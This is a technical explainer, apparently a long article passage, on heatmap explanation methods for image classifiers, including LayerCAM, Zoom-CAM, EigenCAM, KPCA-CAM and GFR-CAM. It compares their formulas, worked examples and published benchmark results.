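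If the later layers use the vertical edge at the leg to recognise a bird, the gradient there is positive and the leg stays in the map. The same filter may respond just as strongly at the fence, but if the gradient there is zero or negative, LayerCAM removes the fence from the map. This works only to the extent that the gradients separate object from background, so a fence that slightly raises the "bird" score stays in the map.

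The outer ReLU usually has no effect. Activations are never negative after a network's own ReLU, and neither are LayerCAM's weights, so the weighted sum can't be negative. The outer ReLU changes the heatmap only when the target layer's output can be negative, for instance if someone takes it before the activation function.

The formula differs from HiResCAM's only in the inner ReLU. Both methods leave a cell dark if its gradients are zero, so at the last convolutional layer of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' partly blocked VGG, LayerCAM would also have put no heat in the blocked rows. But LayerCAM ignores negative contributions, which HiResCAM subtracts from the positive ones at the same cell. LayerCAM's cells therefore do not add up to the class score (apart from the constant term), even in networks where HiResCAM's do.

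### What happens to evidence against the class

The effect of the inner ReLU is easiest to see at the last layer of a network that ends in global average pooling. The gradient there is $w^c_k/Z$ in every cell of feature map $k$, so LayerCAM becomes

$$L^c_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{k:\, w^c_k > 0} w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

This is the original class activation map without the channels that have negative weights. Weighting by location, the method's main idea, has no effect here. The result is also identical to the simplified Grad-CAM with positive gradients that Lerma and Lucas compared with Grad-CAM++.

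Suppose a network has one channel that responds to fur, with a weight of 2 for the class "cat", and one that responds to long muzzles, with a weight of −3. A photograph shows a cat in one cell and a dog in another. With invented activations, and leaving out the constant $1/Z$, the maps for "cat" are:

| | Cell with the cat | Cell with the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Fur activation | 3 | 2 |
| Muzzle activation | 0 | 2 |
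| CAM and Grad-CAM, before the ReLU | 6 | −2 |
| CAM and Grad-CAM, after the ReLU | 6 | 0 |
| LayerCAM | 6 | 4 |

The dog's fur counts towards "cat", but its muzzle counts against "cat" more strongly, so CAM leaves the dog dark. LayerCAM drops the muzzle channel because its gradient is negative, and so colours the dog two-thirds as strongly as the cat. The CAM values before the ReLU average 2, which is the class score, whereas the LayerCAM values average 5.

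The example also contradicts LayerCAM's reputation for finer maps. At this layer, every LayerCAM cell is at least as high as the corresponding CAM cell, because LayerCAM removes only terms that would have lowered it. Switching from Grad-CAM to LayerCAM at the last block of a ResNet-50 may well produce a broader region, and any gain in detail has to come from earlier layers. Maps for similar classes may also become harder to tell apart, since the channels that count against one of them no longer appear.

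A negative weight is not always evidence against the class, either. Suppose a channel has a weight of −1 for "cat" and −4 for every other class. A higher activation lowers all the class scores, but it lowers the others more, so the probability of "cat" rises. LayerCAM still discards the channel, and CAM and Grad-CAM subtract it, because each method uses only one class score at a time.

### Merging the maps of several layers

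To combine layers, LayerCAM enlarges their maps to a common size and takes the highest value at each position. *Combi-CAM* (2026), which introduces a multi-layer method for networks that guess where a photograph was taken, describes LayerCAM in this way. Other methods merge maps differently, and the choice changes the picture a good deal. The table applies three rules to invented values from a shallow and a deep map, both already on a scale from 0 to 1:

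| | Inside of the object | Edge of the object | Background texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow map | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Deep map | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0 |

Taking the maximum across layers gives a filled object with a sharp edge, but it also keeps the background texture at full strength, because a high value in any one layer is enough to highlight a position. Averaging halves the texture but also weakens the object. Multiplication removes the texture, along with most of the object's interior. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2021) chose multiplication in *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* because they found that the usual ways of merging layers obscure the detail from shallow layers with noise.

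LayerCAM's merging also includes a rescaling step. TorchCAM, an open-source library, replaces each value $x$ with $\tanh(2x)$, citing an equation in the LayerCAM paper. On a map that runs from 0 to 1, this turns 0.1 into 0.20, 0.5 into 0.76 and 1 into 0.96, so weak and middling values move closer to the maximum. This could help when a few very high values in a shallow layer's map make the other cells hard to see.

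However, TorchCAM applies the function to every map, including the deep ones. The rescaling preserves order, so wherever the shallow map was below the deep one, it stays below. Apart from small effects of interpolation, taking the maximum of the rescaled maps gives the same result as rescaling the maximum. This brightens the middle range of the merged heatmap but doesn't give the shallow layers more influence, which would require rescaling only the shallow maps.

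### What common software returns

Users who run LayerCAM often get a map from a single layer. *Interpretability methods*, the reference page for the TorchCAM library, defines a class activation map relative to the layer where it is computed, and users can specify one target layer or a list. The TorchCAM quick start runs LayerCAM on a ResNet-18 without naming a layer, so the library chooses. Merging maps from several layers requires a separate function call. One of the library's code examples calls this function after selecting only the last block of a ResNet-18, so it has only one map to merge.

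The guide to another library, MMPretrain's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, notes that LayerCAM works better, especially in lower layers. An example in MMPretrain's documentation runs Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and other methods on a ResNet-50 with the same default target layers. Comparing methods at the same layer is reasonable, but this example does not show how well LayerCAM works on the lower layers it was designed for.

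Even when the layers are the same, the combined heatmap depends on how the library merges their maps. pytorch-grad-cam averages them, which weakens a background texture that appears in only one layer, whereas taking the maximum would keep it. A report that includes a LayerCAM heatmap should probably name both the layers and the merging rule, since "LayerCAM" alone doesn't specify either.

### Zoom-CAM and earlier work on several layers

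*Zoom-CAM* (Shi, Khademi and colleagues, 2020) had already used gradients at each location and combined maps from many layers. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient, including negative gradients, sums over the channels, and applies a ReLU only at the end. At a single layer, Zoom-CAM is therefore LayerCAM without the ReLU on the gradients.

They trust gradients in the middle of a network because, for a given image, each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it. If this pattern stays fixed, the later layers behave like one linear function, and the gradient times the activation is the activation's contribution to the class score, apart from constant terms. Like Grad-CAM's weights, this product doesn't predict the effect of a large change, such as removing the feature.

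Zoom-CAM scales each layer's map to between 0 and 1, enlarges the smaller ones, and takes the maximum at each position. Shi and colleagues also tried averaging, but it smoothed the maps more than they wanted.

Shi and colleagues tested Zoom-CAM on ImageNet with a VGG-16, using all 13 convolutional layers. For the network's top prediction, the localisation error was 59.11% with Zoom-CAM and 61.95% with Grad-CAM. For the top five predictions, it was 48.64% and 52.35%. The difference may come partly from the threshold, because they kept pixels above 25% of the maximum for Zoom-CAM and above 15% for Grad-CAM. It does not come from better classification, because both methods explained the same network.

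Of the single layers, the last one located objects best. Adding earlier layers consistently reduced the error, and combining the last two layers helped especially. This fits the idea that shallow layers can refine a region that a deep layer has found, but are poor at finding it on their own.

Zoom-CAM improved segmentation modestly. On PASCAL VOC 2012, with a ResNet-50, the mean IoU was 38.8% for Zoom-CAM, 38.2% for Score-CAM and 37.1% for Grad-CAM. Shi and colleagues then used the maps, instead of outlines drawn by people, as labels to train a segmentation network. The network reached 64.6%, compared with 63.5% when the labels came from the original CAM.

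The Zoom-CAM paper calls its method the first to use intermediate feature maps to produce such labels. The broader idea of merging features from several layers had already appeared in *Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion* (2019).

### How much each step contributes

Jiang and colleagues applied LayerCAM to object localisation, segmentation and the localisation of defects, and report that its maps were more effective and reliable than those of existing methods. Dong, Jiang and colleagues later ran LayerCAM and Grad-CAM with one stage and with all five stages of a VGG-16, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the two steps. Besides VOC 2012, they used KolektorSDD2, a collection of images of industrial surfaces, some with defects. The table gives the IoU in percent:

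| Method | VOC 2012 | KolektorSDD2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last stage | 25.31 | 25.73 |
| Grad-CAM, five stages | 21.57 | not reported |
| Grad-CAM with positive gradients only, five stages | 26.87 | 33.01 |
| LayerCAM, last stage | 26.14 | 20.50 |
| LayerCAM, five stages | 30.83 | 28.92 |

Including maps from more stages lowered Grad-CAM's score on VOC 2012 by 3.7 points but raised LayerCAM's by 4.7. This supports Jiang and colleagues' claim that their weighting makes shallow layers usable. Dong, Jiang and colleagues' formula adds the stages' maps together instead of taking their maximum, as LayerCAM does, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on LayerCAM's merging rule.

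But much of the gain comes from discarding negative gradients, not from weighting each location separately. With five stages, Grad-CAM's score rose from 21.57% to 26.87% when the researchers averaged only the positive gradients, still with one weight per feature map. Switching from that version to LayerCAM added another 4.0 points, but on the industrial images it lowered the score by 4.1 points. Dong, Jiang and colleagues conclude that merging layers can also help methods with one weight per feature map, contrary to the assumption in the LayerCAM paper.

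At the last stage alone, weighting by location made little difference on VOC 2012. LayerCAM scored 26.14%, and Grad-CAM using only positive gradients scored 26.23%.

Grad-CAM++ scored only 20.32% on VOC 2012, although Lerma and Lucas had found it almost equivalent to Grad-CAM with positive gradients. Nearly equivalent formulas should not differ by six points, so implementation details may matter as much as the choice of method. This suggests caution when interpreting small differences in these figures.

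### Why LayerCAM maps break into patches

A LayerCAM cell is hot only if some channel has both a high activation and a high positive gradient there. In shallow layers, both vary sharply from cell to cell. Edge filters respond along the outline of an evenly coloured object but barely inside it.

The gradients are often even more uneven. VGG uses max pooling between its stages, which passes on only the largest value in each two-by-two block of cells, so the other three cells get a gradient of zero during the backward pass. In a layer that feeds directly into this pooling, at least three-quarters of the gradients in every feature map are zero. Different channels have their largest values in different cells, so adding up the channels fills some of the gaps, but not necessarily all.

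*Relevance-CAM* (2021) attributes noisy maps at intermediate layers to shattered gradients, which are gradients in deep networks that can vary almost like random noise. To avoid them, the method passes the class score itself back through the network and divides it at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it.

Applying a threshold to such an uneven map breaks objects into fragments. If a scratch has hot cells along its length with cooler ones in between, the thresholded map shows several short scratches. Grad-CAM is less prone to this because it averages the gradients over each feature map, so all the cells in that map share one weight. The same averaging also causes Grad-CAM to highlight the fence.

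In *Region-Aware CAM*, Dong, Zou and colleagues (2025) make fragmentation one of their main criticisms of LayerCAM. They attribute it to a mismatch between feature maps and gradients, which fits the arithmetic above. They also describe LayerCAM's regions as under-activated, meaning that too little of the defect is highlighted. Their method, RA-CAM, filters out small gradients before weighting the feature maps.

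They compared the methods on KolektorSDD, which contains 399 images of electrical commutators, 52 of them with defects, and on the larger KolektorSDD2. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that belong to a defect, and recall is the share of defect pixels that the map highlights. All figures are percentages:

| | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM | RA-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| KolektorSDD: IoU | 17.50 | 16.25 | 25.20 |
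| KolektorSDD: precision | 19.27 | 17.76 | 30.74 |
| KolektorSDD: recall | 65.56 | 65.61 | 58.29 |
| KolektorSDD2: IoU | 38.67 | 42.01 | 45.54 |
| KolektorSDD2: precision | 49.19 | 60.46 | 71.18 |
| KolektorSDD2: recall | 64.41 | 57.92 | 55.84 |

RA-CAM beat LayerCAM by 8.95 IoU points on KolektorSDD, but the results there do not support the claim that LayerCAM under-activates. LayerCAM highlighted about as much of the defects as Grad-CAM did, and more than RA-CAM did. Its weakness was low precision, since over four-fifths of the pixels it highlighted were outside the defects. The claim fits KolektorSDD2 better, because LayerCAM had lower recall than Grad-CAM there. But RA-CAM's recall was lower still, and LayerCAM had the highest IoU of the seven existing methods in that test.

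The evidence for fragmentation consists of example heatmaps. None of the measures counts the pieces in a region, so a defect split into five patches can have the same IoU as one with a single gap of the same total area, even though an inspector counting defects would notice the difference.

The classifier seems to matter more than the choice between these heatmap methods. On KolektorSDD2, LayerCAM scored 28.92% in the 2023 paper and 42.01% in the 2025 paper, and Grad-CAM rose by almost the same amount, from 25.73% to 38.67%. Both papers used a VGG-16 and the same type of automatic threshold, but the later network was trained differently and had leaky ReLUs, which let small negative values through. On KolektorSDD, segmentation networks trained on hand-drawn outlines reached 54–56%, more than twice RA-CAM's score.

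### Gradient truncation

Dong, Zou and colleagues also mistakenly write that LayerCAM multiplies feature maps by the signs of the gradients and ignores their size. LayerCAM's formula uses the positive gradient itself, so an activation with a gradient of 3 counts three times as much as an equal activation with a gradient of 1. TorchCAM's code and the formula in the 2023 paper, which has the same first author, also use the positive gradient itself.

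What LayerCAM lacks is a cutoff for small positive gradients. Each one adds little, but a shallow layer has thousands of background cells, and their weak contributions can add up across the channels to visible noise. Gradient truncation removes them. For each feature map, it finds the value below which a chosen percentage of the positive gradients lie. Writing $g^k_{ij}$ for the gradient and $\tau_k$ for this value, the new weight is

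$$\tilde{g}^k_{ij} = \begin{cases} g^k_{ij} & \text{if } g^k_{ij} \ge \tau_k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a feature map has ten positive gradients, removing the smallest 20% sets two of them to zero and leaves the other eight unchanged. This assumes that large gradients are more likely to lie on the object.

In the 2023 tests with five stages, truncating 20% of the positive gradients raised the score of the positive-gradient version of Grad-CAM from 26.87% to 28.34% on VOC 2012 and from 33.01% to 35.37% on KolektorSDD2. The researchers also varied the percentage from 0% to 90% for Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and FullGrad, a method that combines gradients from all convolutional layers. Scores rose and then fell as the percentage increased, presumably because a moderate cutoff removes mostly background and a higher cutoff also starts to remove the defect. Truncating up to about 40% generally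 helped.

In the backward pass, the 2025 version passes a gradient back through each ReLU only if the activation was positive and the gradient exceeds the cutoff, so weak gradients don't reach the target layer. This raised LayerCAM's IoU from 16.25% to 18.65% on KolektorSDD and from 42.01% to 42.95% on KolektorSDD2. The gain on KolektorSDD is only 2.4 points of RA-CAM's 8.95-point lead, so most of that lead must come from other parts of RA-CAM's design.

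Dong, Zou and colleagues suggest choosing the percentage based on the IoU on the training images, but this requires outlines of the defects, which training on image labels is meant to make unnecessary. Their suggested default of 50% is above the range that generally helped in the earlier tests.

Truncation can also add gaps because it removes weak responses wherever they occur, including cells that connect the stronger parts of a scratch. *Region-CAM* (2025) addresses incomplete regions differently, by spreading information from the gradients and features of every stage over more of the object.

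A map can overlap a defect better without being more faithful to the classifier. If a classifier relies on many weak signals, such as a slight change in brightness across a whole surface, truncation deletes those signals and keeps a few strong spots. Filtering during the backward pass is a larger change, because the filtered values are no longer the gradients of the class score. With a cutoff of zero, this filtering is the same as guided backpropagation, which produces the doubtful detail in Guided Grad-CAM.

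## EigenCAM: the first principal component of the feature maps

Unlike Grad-CAM and LayerCAM, EigenCAM uses neither gradients nor class scores. In *Eigen-CAM*, Muhammad and Yeasin (2020) proposed showing the strongest pattern in the feature maps. The method needs only one forward pass. It is class-agnostic, so a photograph gets the same map for "cat" as for "dog".

### From feature maps to one pattern

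EigenCAM arranges the target layer's activations as a matrix $O$, with one row for each grid cell and one column for each channel. At the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, this gives 196 rows and 512 columns. Each row lists how strongly each filter responds at one place in the image.

A singular value decomposition (SVD) then writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest:

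$$O = U \Sigma V^\top = \sum_r \sigma_r \, u_r v_r^\top$$

Each pattern combines a map over the cells ($u_r$), a list of channel weights ($v_r$) and a strength ($\sigma_r$). EigenCAM takes the first list of weights, the first right singular vector, and uses it to add up the channels:

$$L = O v_1, \qquad L_{ij} = \sum_k v_{1k} A^k_{ij}$$

This is the general formula for CAM methods with $v_{1k}$ as the weight of channel $k$ and no final ReLU. The squares of the weights add up to one, and no other weights with this property produce a map with a larger sum of squared values. Principal component analysis usually subtracts each column's mean first, but Muhammad and Yeasin's formula does not.

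EigenCAM does not check whether the strongest pattern matters for the prediction. Muhammad and Yeasin assume that training preserves the relevant features of an image and smooths out the rest, so features that are still strong at the last convolutional layer should be relevant. This is plausible for many photographs, but a channel can respond strongly and have almost the same weight for every class. It then contributes to the map while barely affecting the choice between classes.

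### Why the map resembles overall activation strength

Since activations are never negative after a ReLU, one can always choose the sign of $v_1$ so that none of its weights are negative either. EigenCAM then only adds channels and never subtracts one. If $a_p$ is the row of activations at cell $p$, and $\theta_p$ is the angle between that row and $v_1$, the value of the map at that cell is

$$L_p = \lVert a_p \rVert \cos \theta_p$$

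The first factor is the length of the row, which measures how active the layer is overall in that cell. The second lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the cell's mix of responses resembles the dominant mix in the image. The most active cells largely determine the dominant mix, so the two factors tend to be high in the same places. For a photograph of one object on a plain background, the map is close to a map of the layer's overall activity in each cell.

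This probably explains why EigenCAM often finds the object without any information about the class. *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, the README of the pytorch-grad-cam library, says that it has "no class discrimination, but seems to give great results". *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* describes a 2026 experiment in which the researchers judged by eye that EigenCAM located a single colony more accurately than Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and three other methods. But none of the maps clearly showed a causal link between the colony and the class the network assigned.

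### How the map loses objects and breaks into patches

A single component can't always cover everything that excites the layer. Suppose one filter responds to dogs with an activation of 3 and another responds to cats with an activation of 2. The uncentred map depends on how many cells each animal fills and on whether the animals share a filter:

| | Map at the dog | Map at the cat |
|---|---|---|
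| Each animal fills 10 cells | 3 | 0 |
| The dog fills 10 cells and the cat fills 30 | 0 | 2 |
| Each fills 10 cells, and a fur filter responds to both with 2 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

In the first case, the dog has an energy of 10 × 9 = 90 and the cat has 10 × 4 = 40. The first component consists of the dog filter alone, so the cat disappears from the heatmap. In the second case, the cat has an energy of 120, so the dog disappears even though the dog's activations are still stronger. In the third case, both animals activate the shared fur filter, so both appear in the heatmap, with the cat 55% as bright as the dog.

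The missing animal would appear in the second component, which EigenCAM discards. Parts of one object can disappear in the same way if they activate different filters. If a dog's head and legs share a few filters but its back shares hardly any with either, thresholding the heatmap would leave separate patches at the head and legs. LayerCAM's patches come mainly from uneven gradients, but EigenCAM's can arise even when the activations are smooth.

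Karmani, Sivakaran and colleagues (2024), in *KPCA-CAM*, describe EigenCAM's heatmaps as conservative. In their examples, the maps locate the object accurately but miss some of its features. This is consistent with EigenCAM keeping only the first principal component, although a few example images can't show how often an object is split across several components.

### Centring, clipping and the sign of a component

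Unlike Muhammad and Yeasin's published formula, the pytorch-grad-cam library centres the activations and clips negative values in the heatmap. Its EigenCAM class, of which Hugging Face's *eigen_cam.py* is a copy, passes the activations to a separate projection function. A readable version of that function in the aitlas toolbox subtracts each channel's mean over all cells before the SVD because, according to a comment in the code, the image would otherwise come out negative. The library's base class, also copied on Hugging Face, then sets all negative values to zero and rescales the rest.

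The comment about negative images refers to a sign ambiguity in the SVD. Reversing the signs of both $u_1$ and $v_1$ leaves their product unchanged, so the software can return either version. If it returns the negative version for an uncentred matrix, every cell of the map is zero or negative, and clipping leaves the heatmap blank. Without clipping, min–max scaling would show the most active cells in blue and the least active in red. For non-negative activations, making the weights positive would fix this.

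Centring prevents the blank image because a centred map's values average zero, so some must be positive unless the map is completely flat. But it also changes what a hot cell means, which is now that the cell differs from the image's average in one particular direction. Cells near the average are dark even if many filters respond strongly there, and clipping removes cells that differ in the opposite direction. When an object fills most of the frame, its cells largely determine the average, so parts of it can fall below zero and leave gaps. If two objects lie on opposite sides of the average, the heatmap shows only one of them.

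Centring does not determine the sign either. If the sign is wrong, clipping removes the object and keeps the background. *Seg-Eigen-CAM* (Chung and Ying, 2025) shows such a case for a segmentation model, where a person had a strong negative response and parts of the background had a weaker positive one. The paper's correction reverses the whole map if its lowest value is larger in magnitude than its highest, which highlighted the person in this case. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it assumes that the object produces the most extreme value.

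Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured how often the sign is wrong in a related calculation, an SVD of the gradients. The SVD routine returned the sign opposite to the direction of the mean gradient for all their brain scans and for 90.7% of the VOC photographs. EigenCAM decomposes activations, so its rate may differ, but such high rates suggest that the sign depends much more on the routine's convention than on the image. They also cite PCG-CAM, a gradient-based method that avoids the problem by taking the absolute value of its map. Without that step, its segmentation score fell from 47.6% to 10.2%.

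### The ImageNet results

Muhammad and Yeasin tested EigenCAM on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, drawing boxes from the heatmaps as in the Grad-CAM test. The table gives the localisation errors, in percent, that they report for the network's first guess. The CNN Fixations method traces strong activations from the predicted class back to the image.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 |
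|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 67.19 | 57.20 | 60.09 | 48.34 | 55.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 71.16 | 56.51 | 74.26 | 64.84 | 75.29 |
| Pixel gradients | 65.17 | 61.12 | 61.31 | 57.97 | 67.49 |
| CNN Fixations | 65.70 | 55.22 | 57.53 | 54.31 | 56.72 |
| EigenCAM | 53.02 | 47.67 | 46.28 | 55.26 | 55.07 |

EigenCAM has the lowest error on four of the five networks. On ResNet-101, CAM and CNN Fixations both do better. Muhammad and Yeasin report gains of 12, 7.5, 11 and 2.7 percent for AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and DenseNet. The first three match the differences from the best earlier method in the table, but the difference from CAM on DenseNet is 0.3 points.

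The comparison is also uneven. Muhammad and Yeasin took the earlier methods' figures from *CNN Fixations* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017). They state that Grad-CAM is an exception, but its figures are also identical to those in that paper. Mopuri and colleagues counted a result as correct only if the network predicted the right class and the box overlapped the marked one with an IoU of at least 0.5. EigenCAM had to meet only the overlap condition, because Muhammad and Yeasin scored its boxes on all images, including misclassified ones. They mention this difference and attribute it to the method's independence from class.

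The difference is large enough to reverse the ranking. VGG-16's first guess is wrong for 30.38% of these images, so Grad-CAM's error would be at least that high even with perfect boxes. EigenCAM's box was acceptable for 52.33% of all images. If this share was the same for correctly and incorrectly classified images, only 36.4% of images would have both a correct first guess and an acceptable box. EigenCAM's error would then be 63.6%, compared with Grad-CAM's 56.51%.

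That estimate is probably too harsh, since objects that are easy to classify also tend to be easy to locate. But to equal Grad-CAM under the stricter rule, EigenCAM would need acceptable boxes for 62% of the correctly classified images and only 29% of the others. The published figures don't show whether the gap was that wide. CAM's lead of almost seven points on ResNet-101 is stronger evidence, because CAM achieved it despite the stricter rule.

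The thresholds differed too. Muhammad and Yeasin set theirs between 5% and 15% of the maximum, depending on the network, whereas Mopuri and colleagues used the fixed thresholds from the original CAM and Grad-CAM papers. Mopuri and colleagues also marked the CAM figures for the rebuilt AlexNet and VGG-16 as not comparable, but the EigenCAM paper omits this mark.

Some of the Grad-CAM figures look wrong. GoogLeNet, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 all end in global average pooling, so Grad-CAM and CAM should give the same map at the layer just before the pooling, but Grad-CAM's errors are 14 to 20 points higher than CAM's. Slightly different thresholds are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Mopuri and colleagues may have used another target layer for Grad-CAM or scaled its maps differently, which would have made it easy to outperform.

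### Two demonstrations with adversarial images

An adversarial image contains small changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier give a wrong answer. The Grad-CAM paper describes an adversarial photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, which VGG-16 classified as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" on the altered image still marked the dog and the cat.

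In a test with VGG-16, Muhammad and Yeasin altered two photographs using DeepFool, which looks for a small change that flips the predicted label. EigenCAM's maps were almost identical before and after the change, while those of Grad-CAM and CNN Fixations differed. Muhammad and Yeasin present this as evidence that EigenCAM is robust.

Both methods found the original objects, but the demonstrations test different things. In the first, the researchers chose the original classes rather than "airliner". In the second, the Grad-CAM maps seem to follow the network's new label, which EigenCAM doesn't use. This is hardly a fault in Grad-CAM, because a class-discriminative map should change when the class changes.

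The adversarial noise must have changed the feature maps, even though the EigenCAM map stayed the same. The feature maps are the only input to the fully connected layers, whose weights are fixed, so the class scores could not have changed otherwise. The change barely shows in the first principal component, which is all that EigenCAM displays. Small changes across many channels could have this effect if they add little energy but match the weights of the wrong class. The stable map therefore does not support Muhammad and Yeasin's inference that the noise affects mainly the fully connected layers.

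A viewer would not notice the attack from either map. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" looks convincing because scaling hides how low the class score is, and the EigenCAM map looks the same as it did before the attack. The evidence is also weak. CNN Fixations still located the objects correctly in an earlier DeepFool demonstration by Mopuri and colleagues, which used VGG-16 and two photographs, but it appeared to fail in Muhammad and Yeasin's two photographs.

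### Whether a class-agnostic map can explain a class

EigenCAM produces the same map for every class, so it can't show why the network chose one class over another. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) objects that EigenCAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) adds that the map can highlight structures that dominate the image but do not distinguish the class.

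Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues demonstrated the problem by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, starting with the classifier head, the final part that computes the class scores. EigenCAM's map barely changed when they randomised the head. This is unavoidable because EigenCAM's formula does not use the head's weights. Two networks with the same convolutional layers would get the same map, even if one recognised animals and the other guessed at random.

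Muhammad and Yeasin reply that the convolutional layers may have learned the right features even when the classifier is wrong. They show a photograph that VGG-16 labelled "dogsled" with a probability of 0.543, with "collie" second at 0.133. EigenCAM highlighted the collie, unlike Grad-CAM and CNN Fixations. In another photograph, the network's top prediction was "stole" at 0.153, but EigenCAM highlighted a Windsor tie, the network's third prediction at 0.055. Eshghi and colleagues also list robustness to failures in the final layers as a strength of EigenCAM, and they note its loss of class discrimination.

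The reply correctly describes what EigenCAM shows, which is where the convolutional layers respond most strongly. This is useful for checking whether the network responds to an object at all, or for networks that do not output classes. But although a person looking at the map recognises the collie, the map alone cannot show whether the features there represent a collie, a dog or just fur.

Muhammad and Yeasin also argue that methods which pass gradients or scores back from the output implicitly assume a perfectly accurate classifier. Grad-CAM doesn't need this assumption. For the misclassified photograph, Grad-CAM's map for "dogsled" shows what supported the wrong answer, which is useful to someone trying to correct the network. The user can also request the map for "collie".

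In many photographs, the disagreement has little practical effect. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) acknowledges that EigenCAM cannot give class-specific explanations but cites earlier evidence that its maps closely match features connected to the predicted class. Such a match is likely when one object dominates the image and the network relies on it. The map is least reliable when an explanation matters most, as with the classifier that recognises cars by the road. EigenCAM would hide that fault if the cars excited the filters more strongly than the road did.

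### Eigen-Grad-CAM

One way to make EigenCAM depend on the class is to include gradients before the decomposition. Hugging Face's *eigen_grad_cam.py*, also copied from the pytorch-grad-cam library, multiplies each activation by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, and then applies the same centred projection as for EigenCAM. grad-cam's README describes the result as similar to Grad-CAM but cleaner.

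The map now depends on the class, but it may not show evidence for the class. Energy is a sum of squares, so a negative product counts as much as a positive one of the same size. If the strongest pattern is evidence against the class, the first component will capture that pattern, and its arbitrary sign can make the evidence appear positive. Eigen-Grad-CAM may then highlight a region that lowered the class score. HiResCAM avoids this because it adds the products with their original signs.

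The library also offers a similar step as an option, `eigen_smooth`. For methods with one weight per channel, it multiplies the activations by those weights and takes the first principal component of the result instead of summing over the channels. The README recommends it for removing noise. A heatmap labelled "Grad-CAM" may therefore contain an EigenCAM-like projection, with the same uncertainty about its sign.

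### KPCA-CAM

Karmani and colleagues argue that a weighted sum of channels is too simple to capture the nonlinear relationships in a network's activations. Their method, KPCA-CAM, replaces ordinary principal component analysis with a version that compares cells through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cells' activations are. It fills a matrix $K$ with the similarities between all pairs of cells and projects it onto its first eigenvector $w_1$:

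$$K_{pq} = \kappa(a_p, a_q), \qquad L = K w_1$$

If the kernel is the product $a_p \cdot a_q$, the formula gives the uncentred EigenCAM map, apart from its scale. Karmani and colleagues tried two other kernels. The sigmoid kernel, $\tanh(\gamma \, a_p \cdot a_q + r)$ with $\gamma = 0.1$, levels off for large products, so a few very active cells dominate the map less easily, and moderately active parts of the object become brighter. The RBF kernel depends only on the distance between two cells' activations. With this kernel, the formula as written gives high values to cells that resemble many others, which could include a uniform background.

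With the sigmoid kernel and a threshold of 15%, KPCA-CAM drew an acceptable box for 72.46% of the images that VGG-16 classified correctly, compared with 28.32% for EigenCAM. KPCA-CAM with the RBF kernel reached 63.48%. The low EigenCAM figure is hard to reconcile with the 52.33% implied by Muhammad and Yeasin's results on all images, so the threshold or the implementation probably accounts for part of the gap.

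KPCA-CAM's boxes were better than EigenCAM's, but its heatmaps were not consistently better at finding the regions that the prediction depends on. Karmani and colleagues tested this by blurring the most highlighted quarter of each image and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. On VGG-16, it fell by 55.05 points for the sigmoid version of KPCA-CAM and 54.84 for EigenCAM. On DenseNet-161, it fell by 32.30 points for the sigmoid version and 33.67 for EigenCAM. Like EigenCAM, KPCA-CAM is class-agnostic because it uses only the activations.

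### GFR-CAM and the later components

EigenCAM's second component can show what the first leaves out. In two example photographs, Muhammad and Yeasin used it to highlight a different category from the first component. Safavigerdini, Yaghooti and colleagues build on this idea in *GFR-CAM* (2025), which gives the user a series of maps. They criticise single-component methods for "explanatory tunnel vision", in which one object hides the others.

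GFR-CAM computes its first map from the direction with the most variance, and the researchers describe this map as analogous to EigenCAM's. It then subtracts that map's contribution from every channel, finds the direction with the most variance in what remains, and repeats. In the paper's examples, the second and third maps separate a lizard's head from its limbs and tail, or pick out different objects in a crowded scene. EigenCAM's later components look more diffuse or merge the objects.

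Safavigerdini and colleagues credit this to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, the procedure that does the subtracting. However, they chose its linear version, which removes exactly the first principal component. The strongest direction in the remainder is the second principal component, which EigenCAM would also give if it kept more than one. The two methods should therefore produce the same series of maps from the same matrix, apart from sign.

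The reported differences must come from something else, likely centring, clipping or sign. GFR-CAM's recipe scales each map to between 0 and 1 without clipping it first, which matters especially for later components. When the first uncentred map is positive everywhere, every later map must contain both positive and negative cells. Clipping would remove the negative cells, and the sign of the component determines which regions those are. Even the first maps differed sharply in a pixel-removal test on ResNet-50, where GFR-CAM scored −58.7 and EigenCAM scored −16.2 (lower is better).

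To test the later components, the researchers used a Swin Transformer. They measured how far its confidence fell when it saw only the highlighted region, and how far it fell when they deleted that region. The table gives the average drops in percent:

| | EigenCAM | KPCA-CAM | GFR-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second component: only the region visible | 91.31 | 84.69 | 80.43 |
| Second component: region deleted | 21.73 | 24.93 | 26.03 |
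| Third component: only the region visible | 94.23 | 89.76 | 87.21 |
| Third component: region deleted | 10.30 | 17.44 | 18.63 |

GFR-CAM did best on all four measures, but these reflect confidence in a single class, not whether its later maps find secondary objects. If the first component marks a dog and the second marks a bicycle, an image that shows only the bicycle should sharply reduce the network's confidence in "dog". That drop would suggest that the method had separated the two objects, but it counts as a failure on this test. Checking the separation directly would require comparing each map with the outlines of the different objects. So far, the evidence that GFR-CAM separates objects comes from selected images.

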